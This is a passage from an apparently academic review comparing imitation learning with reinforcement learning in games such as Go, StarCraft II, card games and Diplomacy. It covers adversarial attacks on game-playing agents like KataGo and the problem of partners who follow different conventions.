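where $P$ is the probability that the policy network gives the move and $N$ is how often the search has already tried it. A move with a probability of 30% starts with a bonus 300 times as large as a move with a probability of 0.1%. The same rule applies to the opponent's replies, so the search may hardly examine a reply that the network considers very unlikely.

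Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when $P$ came from the clone than when it came from the RL network, even though the RL network was the stronger player on its own. They suggest this is because humans choose from a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. If they are right, RL made the policy narrower as it made it stronger. That matters against an unusual opponent, because the program has to consider replies it would never choose itself.

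Self-play worked better for training the value network, which estimates who is winning. Silver and colleagues first trained one on results from human games, but it partly memorised them, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then generated more than 30 million new games. In each, the clone played up to a random point, the program made one random legal move, and the RL network played both sides to the end. They kept only the position just after the random move and the game's result. Human players would never have reached many of these positions. A network trained on them had errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

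### AlphaGo Zero copies its own search

AlphaGo Zero used no human games and started from random play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared it with a clone of human play that had the same network design. The clone predicted 60.4% of human moves in the KGS test set, and it predicted both the moves and the results of professional games better than the self-play network did. But when both networks guided a search, AlphaGo Zero overtook the clone within 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

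The study seems to pit imitation directly against RL, but AlphaGo Zero's policy also learns by imitation. In every position of a self-play game, the program searches ahead, and the search gives each move $a$ a probability $\pi_a$ based on how often it tried that move. Training then minimises

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $p_a$ is the probability that the network gives move $a$, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. If $\pi$ gives all its probability to a recorded human move, the middle term is the loss for behaviour cloning. Silver and colleagues used this version of the formula, with less weight on the result, to train the comparison clone.

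AlphaGo Zero's policy is therefore trained to imitate a search that the network itself guides. Reward still drives the improvement, because game results train the value estimates, and better estimates improve the search. The process resembles DAgger, except that the search, which serves as the expert, also plays the games and gets stronger as the learner does.

AlphaGo Zero therefore differs from the human clone in more than its objective. It learned to copy its own search, which became far stronger than the KGS players, and had 4.9 million games to learn from, while the KGS records contain about 160,000. A clone of a strong search can play very well. After a longer run of 40 days, a larger AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055 without any search, close to the 3,144 of the complete AlphaGo program that beat the European champion. With search, the same network was rated 5,185.

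Silver and colleagues also tried to vary the games. For the first 30 moves, the program chose each move at random in proportion to the search's visit counts. In every position, it also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities, with a weight of 25%, so that the search might try any legal move. But training used only the latest 500,000 games. After three hours the program played like a beginner who captures stones greedily, and after ten it still favoured a weak corner move. Games from those stages dropped out of the training data long before the end, so the program did not keep practising against the many kinds of weak play it had gone through. Researchers have since found blind spots in strong Go programs.

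Human games were not necessary for reaching the highest level. AlphaGo Zero, which trained without them, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had a rating of 4,858 and used the same algorithm, but was first trained to imitate human players. It also used hand-designed inputs, so the imitation may not explain why it lost.

### AlphaStar against people

AlphaStar's agents first learned from 971,000 human replays, then trained in the league for 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues entered both the cloned agents and the final agents in StarCraft II's online matchmaking system, with these ratings:

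| Race | Cloned agent | Final agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 2,668 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 2,101 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 2,291 |

On average, the cloned agents ranked above 84% of human players and the final agents above 99.8%. The clones had learned from players on the same online ladder, so their opponents in this test were fairly similar to the players in their training data. The league contained no human players, so the final agents' higher ranking is good evidence that what an agent learns against artificial opponents can transfer to people, at least if it started from human replays.

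A better-tuned clone, such as the later one by Mathieu and colleagues, would probably have narrowed these gaps, but by far less than 2,000 points.

The ladder games don't show how the final agents would do against someone who could study them, because the agents played under anonymous accounts and the matchmaking system kept changing their opponents. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the test does not directly measure how easily an opponent could exploit the agents in repeated games.

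The ladder results are a check on orthonormal's theory that league training left the Protoss and Terran agents weak against human Zerg players. Against Zerg players, the final Protoss agent was rated 6,297, slightly above its overall rating, and the Terran agent was rated 5,971, slightly below its overall rating. These ratings come from only 12 and 15 games, so a modest weakness is still possible, but there is no sign of a large one.

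### RL without human data

Vinyals and colleagues also ran smaller experiments to find out which parts of the method mattered. These used one map, only Protoss agents and a shorter training run, with no exploiters unless stated. The test opponents included 40 early players from the full league and 17 agents that had each trained to follow a particular human strategy. Ratings are set so that a bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

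| Agent | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Clone of human players | 936 |
| RL, starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the clone | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

RL without human data was rated 787 points below imitation, and below even the "very easy" bot. Starting RL from the imitation policy raised that policy's rating by only 84 points. The largest gain, 380 points, came from penalising the agent throughout RL whenever its action probabilities differed from the imitation policy's. Giving the agent a build order and a list of units from a human game, and rewarding it for following them, added another 140. RL was clearly valuable here, but mainly when the agent was also strongly encouraged to stay close to human play.

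Useful strategies in StarCraft II are hard to find by chance. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often if it starts building air units without knowing how to use them, so training discourages the attempt. It would have to perform thousands of steps correctly before seeing any benefit from air units. Human replays show complete strategies of this kind.

RL might still be able to learn StarCraft II from scratch, since a longer run or a different reward might do better than this experiment did. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, cites OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, as evidence that RL through self-play can reach a superhuman level in complex games. But OpenAI Five relied on hand-designed rewards, and its developers simplified some of the rules, as Vinyals and colleagues note.

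The pull towards human play also makes it hard to tell which method caused a particular mistake. In one ladder game, AlphaStar's Terran agent trapped its new units behind its own factories. Terran buildings can fly, so it could have lifted one out of the way, but it destroyed a building and began rebuilding it before the units could get out. According to the replay file, the player was the midpoint agent, which had begun as a clone, spent 27 days in the league and ranked among the top 0.5% of players. Someone discussing the game online thought the mistake was typical of a clone, which wouldn't know how to recover. The mistake may have originated in imitation, but the RL training had not removed it.

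### Who AlphaStar trained against

The same series of experiments compared different choices of training opponents. Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by recording each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
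| Plain self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Self-play and prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the combined method on average, but much weaker in the worst case. An agent can therefore be strong overall and still lose to a strategy it used to beat. A test against a few typical opponents would probably miss this weakness.

Adding main exploiters to the combined method raised its rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. However, 20 of the test opponents were early league exploiters, so some of this gain may come from practice against similar opponents. All these agents learned by RL, so the 681-point gap between the worst and best results came from the choice of training opponents alone.

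Vinyals and colleagues also tested the full league's main agents against the 17 agents that followed fixed human strategies and had no part in the league. Over the 44 days, the main agents beat a growing share of them. (The graph's caption describes the reverse, but its axis label and the main text support this reading.) These opponents were not completely unfamiliar, because they learned by a similar method to the main agents, which had also practised human strategies.

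One of the 17 strategies was a cannon rush, an early attack in which a player builds defensive cannons inside the opponent's base. Despite this test, Huang, Wu and colleagues report in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that human grandmasters easily beat AlphaStar on the ladder with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They attribute this to poor scouting, as AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was building. They base this on watching the published replays. If they are right, practising against an artificial agent's version of a strategy does not necessarily prepare a program for a skilled human's version.

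### Later StarCraft II leagues

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce AlphaStar with less computing power, using 288 graphics processors where AlphaStar had used 3,072 specialised processor cores. They built a league for games between Zerg players on a single map, and first copied AlphaStar's arrangement of main agents and exploiters. The agents kept getting stronger, but within five days of training the league had very little variety in its strategies.

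To restore variety, the researchers sorted some of the human replays by the units or strategies that the players used, and trained six clones on the resulting sets. New exploiters started from these clones, so they began with different styles of play. Other exploiters continued from past players that still had weaknesses. This worked much better, which suggests that varied human records can improve RL by supplying more varied opponents.

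After five days of training with this league, the main agent could beat the game's built-in "Insane" bot, although it had never trained against any built-in bot. It later won 14 of 15 games against three strong human players, two of whom specialised in races other than Zerg. The cloned agent won 90% of its games against a weaker built-in bot, so these results don't show which agent coped better with unfamiliar play.

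Researchers have also applied league training to other games. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes a league for simulated football. The main agent mostly plays opponents it has trouble beating, while an exploiter starts from scratch in every generation and trains only against the newest main agent. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) aims to train exploiters on less data.

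Huang and colleagues found another weakness in league training when they built their own version of AlphaStar. As the main agent became stronger, the exploiters gradually stopped finding ways to beat it. Their improved program, ROA-Star, gives each exploiter a particular human strategy to pursue. Some exploiters refine strategies that the main agent already wins with often, and others try strategies that it has not learned to carry out properly.

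ROA-Star also includes a network, trained on human replays, that infers the opponent's hidden units and buildings from what is visible. During RL, the agent receives a reward when its scouting makes these inferences more accurate.

Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their version of AlphaStar for ten days each with equal computing power, then tested both against every player from both leagues. ROA-Star won 84% of its games on average and AlphaStar won 70%. ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any one player was 44%, while AlphaStar's was 1%. These figures don't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because each program faced its own training opponents as well as the other's, and AlphaStar's worst opponent may have been one of ROA-Star's strongest agents.

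A smaller experiment provides better evidence. Huang and colleagues trained four opponents outside the leagues, each to follow one strategy. They then compared two AlphaStar agents after five days of training, only one of which had the inference network and the scouting reward.

| Opponent's strategy | AlphaStar | With inference and scouting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Void Ray push | 54% | 60% |
| Hidden Dark Shrine | 50% | 56% |
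| Stalkers | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptor push | 48% | 58% |

The standard AlphaStar agent won 22% of its games against the Stalker strategy. The agent with better information about its opponent won 52% and changed its choice of buildings more readily to suit the opponent. Both agents learned by RL to win games, so the improvement came from the better information. Five days of training with RL alone had not produced this flexibility in choosing buildings, and human records helped to supply it.

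ROA-Star also played 20 games against each of three professional players, who knew they were looking for its weaknesses. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. ROA-Star won 12 games against one player and 10 against each of the others. Its win rate started high and fell as the players learned more about it and tried more strategies. AlphaStar's ladder games could not have shown such a decline because they were anonymous. Huang and colleagues report no such series for a cloned agent, so it is unclear whether a clone's win rate would have fallen faster.

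## How reinforcement-learned policies fail against opponents they never trained on

AlphaStar and its successors needed varied leagues because RL rewards a policy only for beating the opponents it meets. If those opponents are few or similar, the policy can win nearly all its training games and still have serious weaknesses. For example, a self-taught Go program far stronger than any human lost almost every game it played against an opponent that amateurs can beat. Researchers have documented such failures in detail, but have done much less to test whether cloned policies would be more robust.

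### What a narrow set of opponents teaches

Suppose a policy $\pi$ trains against opponents $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$ and meets opponent $\sigma_k$ in a share $w_k$ of its games. RL tries to raise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, u(\pi, \sigma_k)$$

where $u(\pi,\sigma_k)$ is the policy's average result against $\sigma_k$. The policy with the highest $J$ is a best response to this mix of opponents. No other opponent appears in the formula, so positions that only other opponents would bring about have no effect on training. The cloning loss has the same gap for positions missing from the records.

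RL can also train away precautions that its opponents never test. Here are some invented win rates for a policy that either guards against an early attack or doesn't:

| | Opponent who never attacks early | Opponent who attacks early |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | 68% | 60% |
| Doesn't guard | 70% | 20% |

Guarding helps overall only if early attackers appear in more than about 5% of the training games. Below that, RL tends to train the policy not to guard, which leaves it much weaker against an early attacker. A clone of cautious players would still guard even if nobody in the records ever attacked early, because it copies what the players did whether or not it helped them win. In this case imitation generalises better, at least until an attack comes and the clone has to keep playing from unfamiliar positions.

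### Swapping partners from separate training runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how closely policies fit the players they trained with. They trained pairs of policies by independent RL, in which each learner treats the other player as part of its environment. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired each player with partners from the other runs. Joint-policy correlation is the resulting loss of reward:

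$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

where $\bar D$ is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ is the average for swapped pairs. Every policy plays in both kinds of pair, so differences in strength largely cancel out.

The main test was laser tag, played on a grid where each player sees only its surroundings. A player who hits the other twice with a light beam earns a point and sends the other to a new starting place. There were two other games, one in which players collected apples and one in which they walked to their destinations.

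| Game | Trained together | Swapped | Loss | Loss with training against mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, map 2 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 6% |
| Laser tag, map 3 | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 13% |
| Laser tag, map 4 | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 15% |
| Collecting apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | None |

(The paper prints losses of 62.5% and 8.2% for map 3, which don't match its own averages.)

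Swapping partners hardly mattered in the games where players could ignore each other. In laser tag, it reduced the reward by a third to nearly three quarters, even though the new partner had been trained by an identical process. Players lose no points when hit, so those who learn together may settle into habits that earn points for both, and part of the drop may come from losing that coordination. The measure would not work in this form for a zero-sum game, where the two players' rewards always add up to zero.

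The last column comes from a method that trains against mixtures of policies. In its basic form, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each player starts with a random policy. RL then trains a new policy against a mixture of the other player's existing policies. The new policy joins the collection, and the algorithm recalculates the mixture from the results of games between all of them. Lanctot and colleagues used a faster variant with a fixed number of levels. On map 4, three levels cut the loss from 72% to 25%, five cut it to 16%, and ten cut it to 15%, so most of the benefit came from the first few levels. But on two of the three laser-tag maps, pairs that trained together with this method scored 7% less than pairs trained together by independent RL.

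### A defender that could have learned a perfect rule

A policy may do badly against a new opponent because no single way of playing suits both the old opponent and the new one. Raghu, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?*, ruled this out by using a game with a known perfect strategy. (Irpan is the same Alex Irpan who later wrote about AlphaStar.)

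An attacker has pieces on a ladder with levels from 0 to $K$ and wins by getting one to the top. On each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two groups. The defender destroys one group, and the pieces in the other move up a level. If $n_i$ pieces stand on level $i$, the potential of the position is

$$\phi = \sum_{i=0}^{K} n_i\, 2^{-(K-i)}$$

A piece one level below the top counts as 1/2, a piece two levels below as 1/4, and so on. If the total, $\phi$, starts below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the group with the higher total. The surviving group has at most half of $\phi$, and moving up a level doubles its value, so $\phi$ never rises. A piece at the top would count as 1, so no piece ever reaches it.

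This rule works against every attacker. But when Raghu and colleagues used RL to train a defender against an optimal attacker, it did much worse against a different attacker that should have been easier to beat. The optimal attacker divides the pieces as evenly as possible, while the new one put only 10% to 40% of the potential in the smaller group, which makes the right choice more obvious. The original training may have taught the defender little about this choice, because it hardly matters which of two nearly equal groups the defender destroys. Trained defenders sometimes even destroyed an empty group instead of one containing a piece.

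Another defender trained against an attacker that was itself learning by RL. In an experiment with eight random seeds, this defender generalised noticeably better to the uneven attacker, which neither defender had faced in training. A learning attacker presumably makes many uneven divisions before it masters even ones, so the defender trains on both. A perfect opponent is therefore not always the best one to train against, for much the same reason that a policy cloned from records of equilibrium play can be unprepared for other opponents.

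### Two card games with different lessons

*Alpha-Kitten* tested whether more practice against fixed, varied opponents helps an agent beat opponents it never trained on. The study used Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Two of its training recipes start from the same imitation-trained network and use an opponent pool of 30 fixed players and a growing number of the learner's own past versions. The fixed players include agents trained with five different algorithms, a rule-based bot and a random player. One recipe reserves 40% of its opponent draws for the fixed players, and the other sets no minimum.

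| Test | No minimum | 40% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against two language models | 85.2% | 92.7% |
| Win rate against the random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Win rate against the rule-based bot | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Average rank among 20 trained agents (1 is best) | 14.0 | 17.7 |

The minimum helped against every outsider, but only the language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, were held out, since the random player and the rule-based bot were both in the training pool. Both language models were also weak players, and Qwen won only half its games against the random player. The result is therefore evidence that the minimum helps beat weak players with unfamiliar styles, but it doesn't test resistance to strong ones.

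Each recipe also used only one random seed. Playing against fixed opponents doesn't explain all the differences between recipes. A third recipe started from random weights, with the random player as its only fixed opponent, and met that player in about 3% of its games by the end. It won 87.6% of its games against the language models, slightly more than the recipe with 30 fixed opponents and no minimum.

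*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about fixed opponents. In Big 2, four players compete to get rid of their cards first, so an average player wins 25% of games. Patwa trained each policy for 320,000 games on one of three schedules, then tested it against three kinds of scripted bot, the strongest of which is "Smart".

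| Training opponents | Against Random | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version of itself | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier versions of itself | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The policy trained only against Smart did worse against Smart than a self-play policy that had never trained against it, so it was still far from a best response. Patwa suggests that a predictable opponent keeps leading the game into the same kinds of position, while in self-play the opponent improves along with the learner.

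The amount of data may matter just as much. In self-play, the learner controlled all four seats and learned from every player's decisions. Against Smart it controlled one seat, so the same number of games gave it about a quarter as many decisions to learn from. The 3-percentage-point advantage of current over earlier versions could also easily be chance, since each result comes from 1,000 test games and each schedule had one training run.

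The two studies changed self-play in different ways, which can easily have opposite effects. In Exploding Kittens, the minimum added varied opponents to a long training run of 1.25 million games, and the agents still played about 40% of their later games against their own past versions. In Big 2, the Smart-only schedule replaced self-play with a single bot during a short run.

### Opponents trained to beat one policy

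In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents specifically to exploit the policy they faced, unlike the opponents discussed so far. They froze a policy, the "victim", and used RL to train an adversary rewarded only for beating it. The adversary's success is a lower limit on how exploitable the victim is, because a better adversary might win more often.

The victims were policies for simulated robots that had trained by self-play against random old versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% after less than 3% as much training as the runner. The adversary fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched.

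To find out why, Gleave and colleagues masked the victim's view of its opponent, so that the opponent always seemed to be in a typical starting position.

| Blocker | Win rate against the normal runner | Win rate against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse against a normal blocker when it couldn't see its opponent, but it beat the adversary almost every time under the same condition. The adversary was therefore winning because its posture affected the runner's network, not because it physically blocked the runner.

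Unfamiliar behaviour alone rarely beat the runner, however. A blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games, although the runner had trained against neither. In a penalty shootout, such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so robustness to odd behaviour varied between games. A policy can therefore handle many unfamiliar opponents and still lose to one found by deliberate search.

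Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Including normal blockers in the retraining mostly prevented this, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the original adversary had beaten the original runner. These adversaries had to physically trip the runner, so retraining apparently fixed the first weakness but not the others.

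### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The robot policies were clumsy by human standards, so a stronger policy might have resisted attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, by playing itself and training its policy to copy its own search. The adversary also used search, and could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

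The first adversary exploited a scoring rule by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched program and found something more serious. The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack also works against the unpatched program:

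| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 steps, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary was trained with 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but it loses to amateurs. Self-play made KataGo better than people at handling almost every situation that arises in its own games, but it did not teach KataGo to judge a shape that amateurs can handle.

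Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but it is surprising that such a weak player won any games. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is a huge advantage.

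### Three attempts to defend Go programs

A fairly small change to training can defend against a known attack. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against these networks and tested two other defences.

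One defence trained the defender and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved defender. The other defence changed the network's design. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain its trouble with large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

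| Defended program | New attack | Program's search steps | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, by the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
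| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Most of the other successful attacks still used rings of stones, but varied the size of the rings or the stones inside them. Human players find these variations minor and no harder to defend against. The networks evidently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general principle.

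The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary almost stopped winning when the nine-round defender searched more deeply. But finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, which limits how many attacks a defender can be trained against this way. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster attack methods, or training against populations of policies with methods such as PSRO, which might discover cyclic attacks without anyone pointing them out. PSRO needs a lot of data to train so many best responses. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) reduces this by reusing the same games to train new policies for several players. The simplest version was hampered by the biases of offline learning in complex games, but versions with extra exploration matched PSRO's accuracy with far less data. The experiments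 don't include Go.

### How an attacker's preparation changes the result

ByteRL won the last Legends of Code and Magic competition by a large margin. It was trained with a form of self-play that its developers say converges to a Nash equilibrium. *Learning to Beat ByteRL* shows that its play was still exploitable. The researchers took the clone of ByteRL described earlier, which won 42.4% of games against the original, and trained it with RL to beat ByteRL. For comparison, they also trained attackers from random weights.

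The game generates a new pool of cards each time, and both players draft their decks from it. To make the task easier, the researchers limited the number of pools and let ByteRL draft the attacker's deck as well as its own.

| Number of card pools | Attack starting from the clone | Attack starting from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90% | 81% |
| 128 | 80% | 81% |
| 512 | 73% | 53% |
| 1,024 | 54% | 42% |

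With 32 pools, the attackers could learn both the particular cards and ByteRL's habits, whereas ByteRL had trained for the full game. With 1,024 pools, the better attacker won barely more than half its games. The study shows that ByteRL is highly exploitable when the attacker can prepare for a limited set of cards, but it doesn't show the same for the full game. Some of the drop in win rate may also come from limited training, since each run stopped after at most 1,000 rounds.

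Attacks were stronger in most settings when the attacker first learned to copy the victim. A weak attack can therefore mean either that the victim is robust or that the attacker had a poor starting point. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes two kinds of attacker against its agents. One treats the victim as a black box, while the other starts from the victim's own networks and trains them further, with a change that makes them learn a best response to the victim.

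### Whether cloned policies resist attack better

A policy cloned from human games might share KataGo's weakness against cyclic groups, even though people deal with them easily. The clone learns people's moves, not the reasoning behind them, and their games may contain few such positions. Tseng and colleagues cite a Go network that Wu and colleagues trained by supervised learning, which combined convolutional and transformer parts. It handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network did, but remained vulnerable. This result doesn't show how a network trained only on human games would do, because the training games for such networks came from Go programs as well as people.

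KataGo's own policy learns partly by imitation, so its failure most clearly shows how narrow the range of self-play games is. Training another policy to imitate those games would not widen that range.

Clones can be just as easy to exploit. The plain Connect Four clone won no games against an opponent trained to attack it, although it had learned from a perfect solver. Wang and colleagues point out that a self-play learner tends to discover easy exploits in its own games and learn to stop them. A purely cloned policy doesn't play games during training, so it has no chance to do this. Self-play still misses some weaknesses, but finding the cyclic attack took over 2,200 GPU-days.

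Raghu and colleagues found another possible weakness of supervised learning in their attacker-defender game. They labelled the positions that an RL defender met during training with the correct moves, then trained a network of the same design to predict those moves. The supervised network made more correct moves than the RL defender but won less often. It made more "fatal" mistakes, which turn a won position into a lost one. The prediction loss, unlike RL, gives such mistakes no extra weight. An opponent who looks for fatal mistakes could probably exploit this difference, but the experiment did not include such an opponent.

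The closest direct comparison comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move simultaneously, played here without negotiation ("no-press"). *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) attacks both a network that imitates human players and networks improved by RL. The attackers search for good replies using candidate moves from the human-imitation network and a value network from a separate RL run. The researchers note that they may have had a worse value function for games against the imitation network than for the others. This would weaken the attacker and could make the imitation network look more robust than it is.

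*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) uses RL to train attackers against two cloned policies, one that imitates people and one that imitates SearchBot, the paper's search-based program. According to the paper, SearchBot itself is almost certainly less exploitable than its clone, so cloning a strong player can add weaknesses that the player doesn't have. But this experiment compares two clones, neither of which learned to win by RL.

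None of these studies gives equally capable attackers the same training budget against a clone and an RL policy of similar strength, so a properly matched comparison still seems to be missing. ByteRL and its clone would be a good pair to start with, since the clone wins 42% of the games between them. Researchers could train the same attackers against each policy on the same card pools and compare how far each one's win rate falls.

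## Games where players depend on shared conventions

In games with partners, or with several rivals who can help one another, a policy has to fit in with what the other players expect, which isn't necessary in Go. It can therefore do very well with copies of itself and badly with a competent stranger who isn't trying to beat it. Human demonstrations should help most in these games, because they show which conventions people follow. They do help, but policies trained only by imitation have often been weak players even here. The best policies have mostly combined RL with a model of human play or with a wide range of training partners.

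### Why some equilibria mix and others don't

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is safe against strangers. Suppose that two separate self-play runs each find a Nash equilibrium, $(\mu_1,\nu_1)$ in one run and $(\mu_2,\nu_2)$ in the other, where $\mu$ is player 1's policy and $\nu$ is player 2's. All equilibria of such a game give player 1 the same average result, $v$. Playing $\mu_1$ guarantees player 1 at least $v$ against anyone, and playing $\nu_2$ guarantees that player 2 concedes at most $v$ to anyone. So if these two policies meet, player 1's average result $u$ satisfies

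$$v \le u(\mu_1,\nu_2) \le v$$

and they do exactly as well as if they had come from the same run. When $v$ is zero, as in rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium policy never loses on average. Real programs such as KataGo fall short of this, but self-play at least aims at a policy that would be safe against everyone.

Suppose two drivers meet on an unmarked road. Each must keep left or right, and both score 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they crash.

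| | Driver B keeps left | Driver B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Driver A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two drivers approach each other, it is an equilibrium for both to keep left or for both to keep right, but a driver who keeps left will crash into one who keeps right. A self-play run typically settles on one side by chance. More self-play won't teach the policy to drive with partners who keep to the other side, because it already gets the highest possible score with copies of itself.

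Demonstrations prepare a policy for new people only if those people share the conventions of the recorded ones. A policy cloned from records of British drivers would safely pass any British driver, including those absent from the records, but it would crash every time it tried to pass a driver in France, where people drive on the right. A policy trained by self-play could settle on either side of the road, so it would safely pass all British drivers or none, depending on the training run.

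A human's mistakes can also raise a program's score in a competitive game but lower it in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In the competitive tree, the program picks a branch where it expects to score 3, but it scores 7 because the human replies badly. In the cooperative tree, it picks a branch that could earn both players 8, but they get 1 because the human replies badly.

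The guarantee also fails with three or more players, even if the points always add up to the same total, because two players can help each other against a third. Self-play has still worked well in six-player poker, where players have little scope to cooperate.

### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy is zero-sum, but its seven players can hardly make progress alone. They compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. A unit can support an attack by another unit, including another player's, but only if their simultaneous orders match exactly. If two players would both gain from attacking a third, they have to settle who attacks, who supports and where. In the no-press version they can't discuss this, so they face much the same problem as the drivers on the unmarked road.

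*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* introduced DORA, an agent that learned the game by self-play with no human data. On each turn, DORA takes a limited set of candidate moves for every player, estimates the outcomes of their combinations, and calculates an approximate equilibrium. Its networks then learn from the result. DORA finds new candidates by making local changes to moves that already look good, because random orders are almost always useless.

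Each test game had one copy of one agent and six copies of another. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Clone of human players | SearchBot | 2.1% |
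| RL agent that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| RL agent that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot combines networks trained on human games with a one-turn search. DORA and SearchBot each score below 14.3% when playing alone among copies of the other. If one were simply the better player, it should score above 14.3%. The two DORA runs are even clearer evidence, because they used the same method and each still does badly among copies of the other. The most likely explanation is that they settled on different conventions.

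The imitation-learned policy scored 2.1% against six SearchBots, although all seven players had learned from human games. DORA scored about five times as much, even though its conventions did not match those of the SearchBots. The imitator's familiarity with human play did not make up for its weakness as a player.

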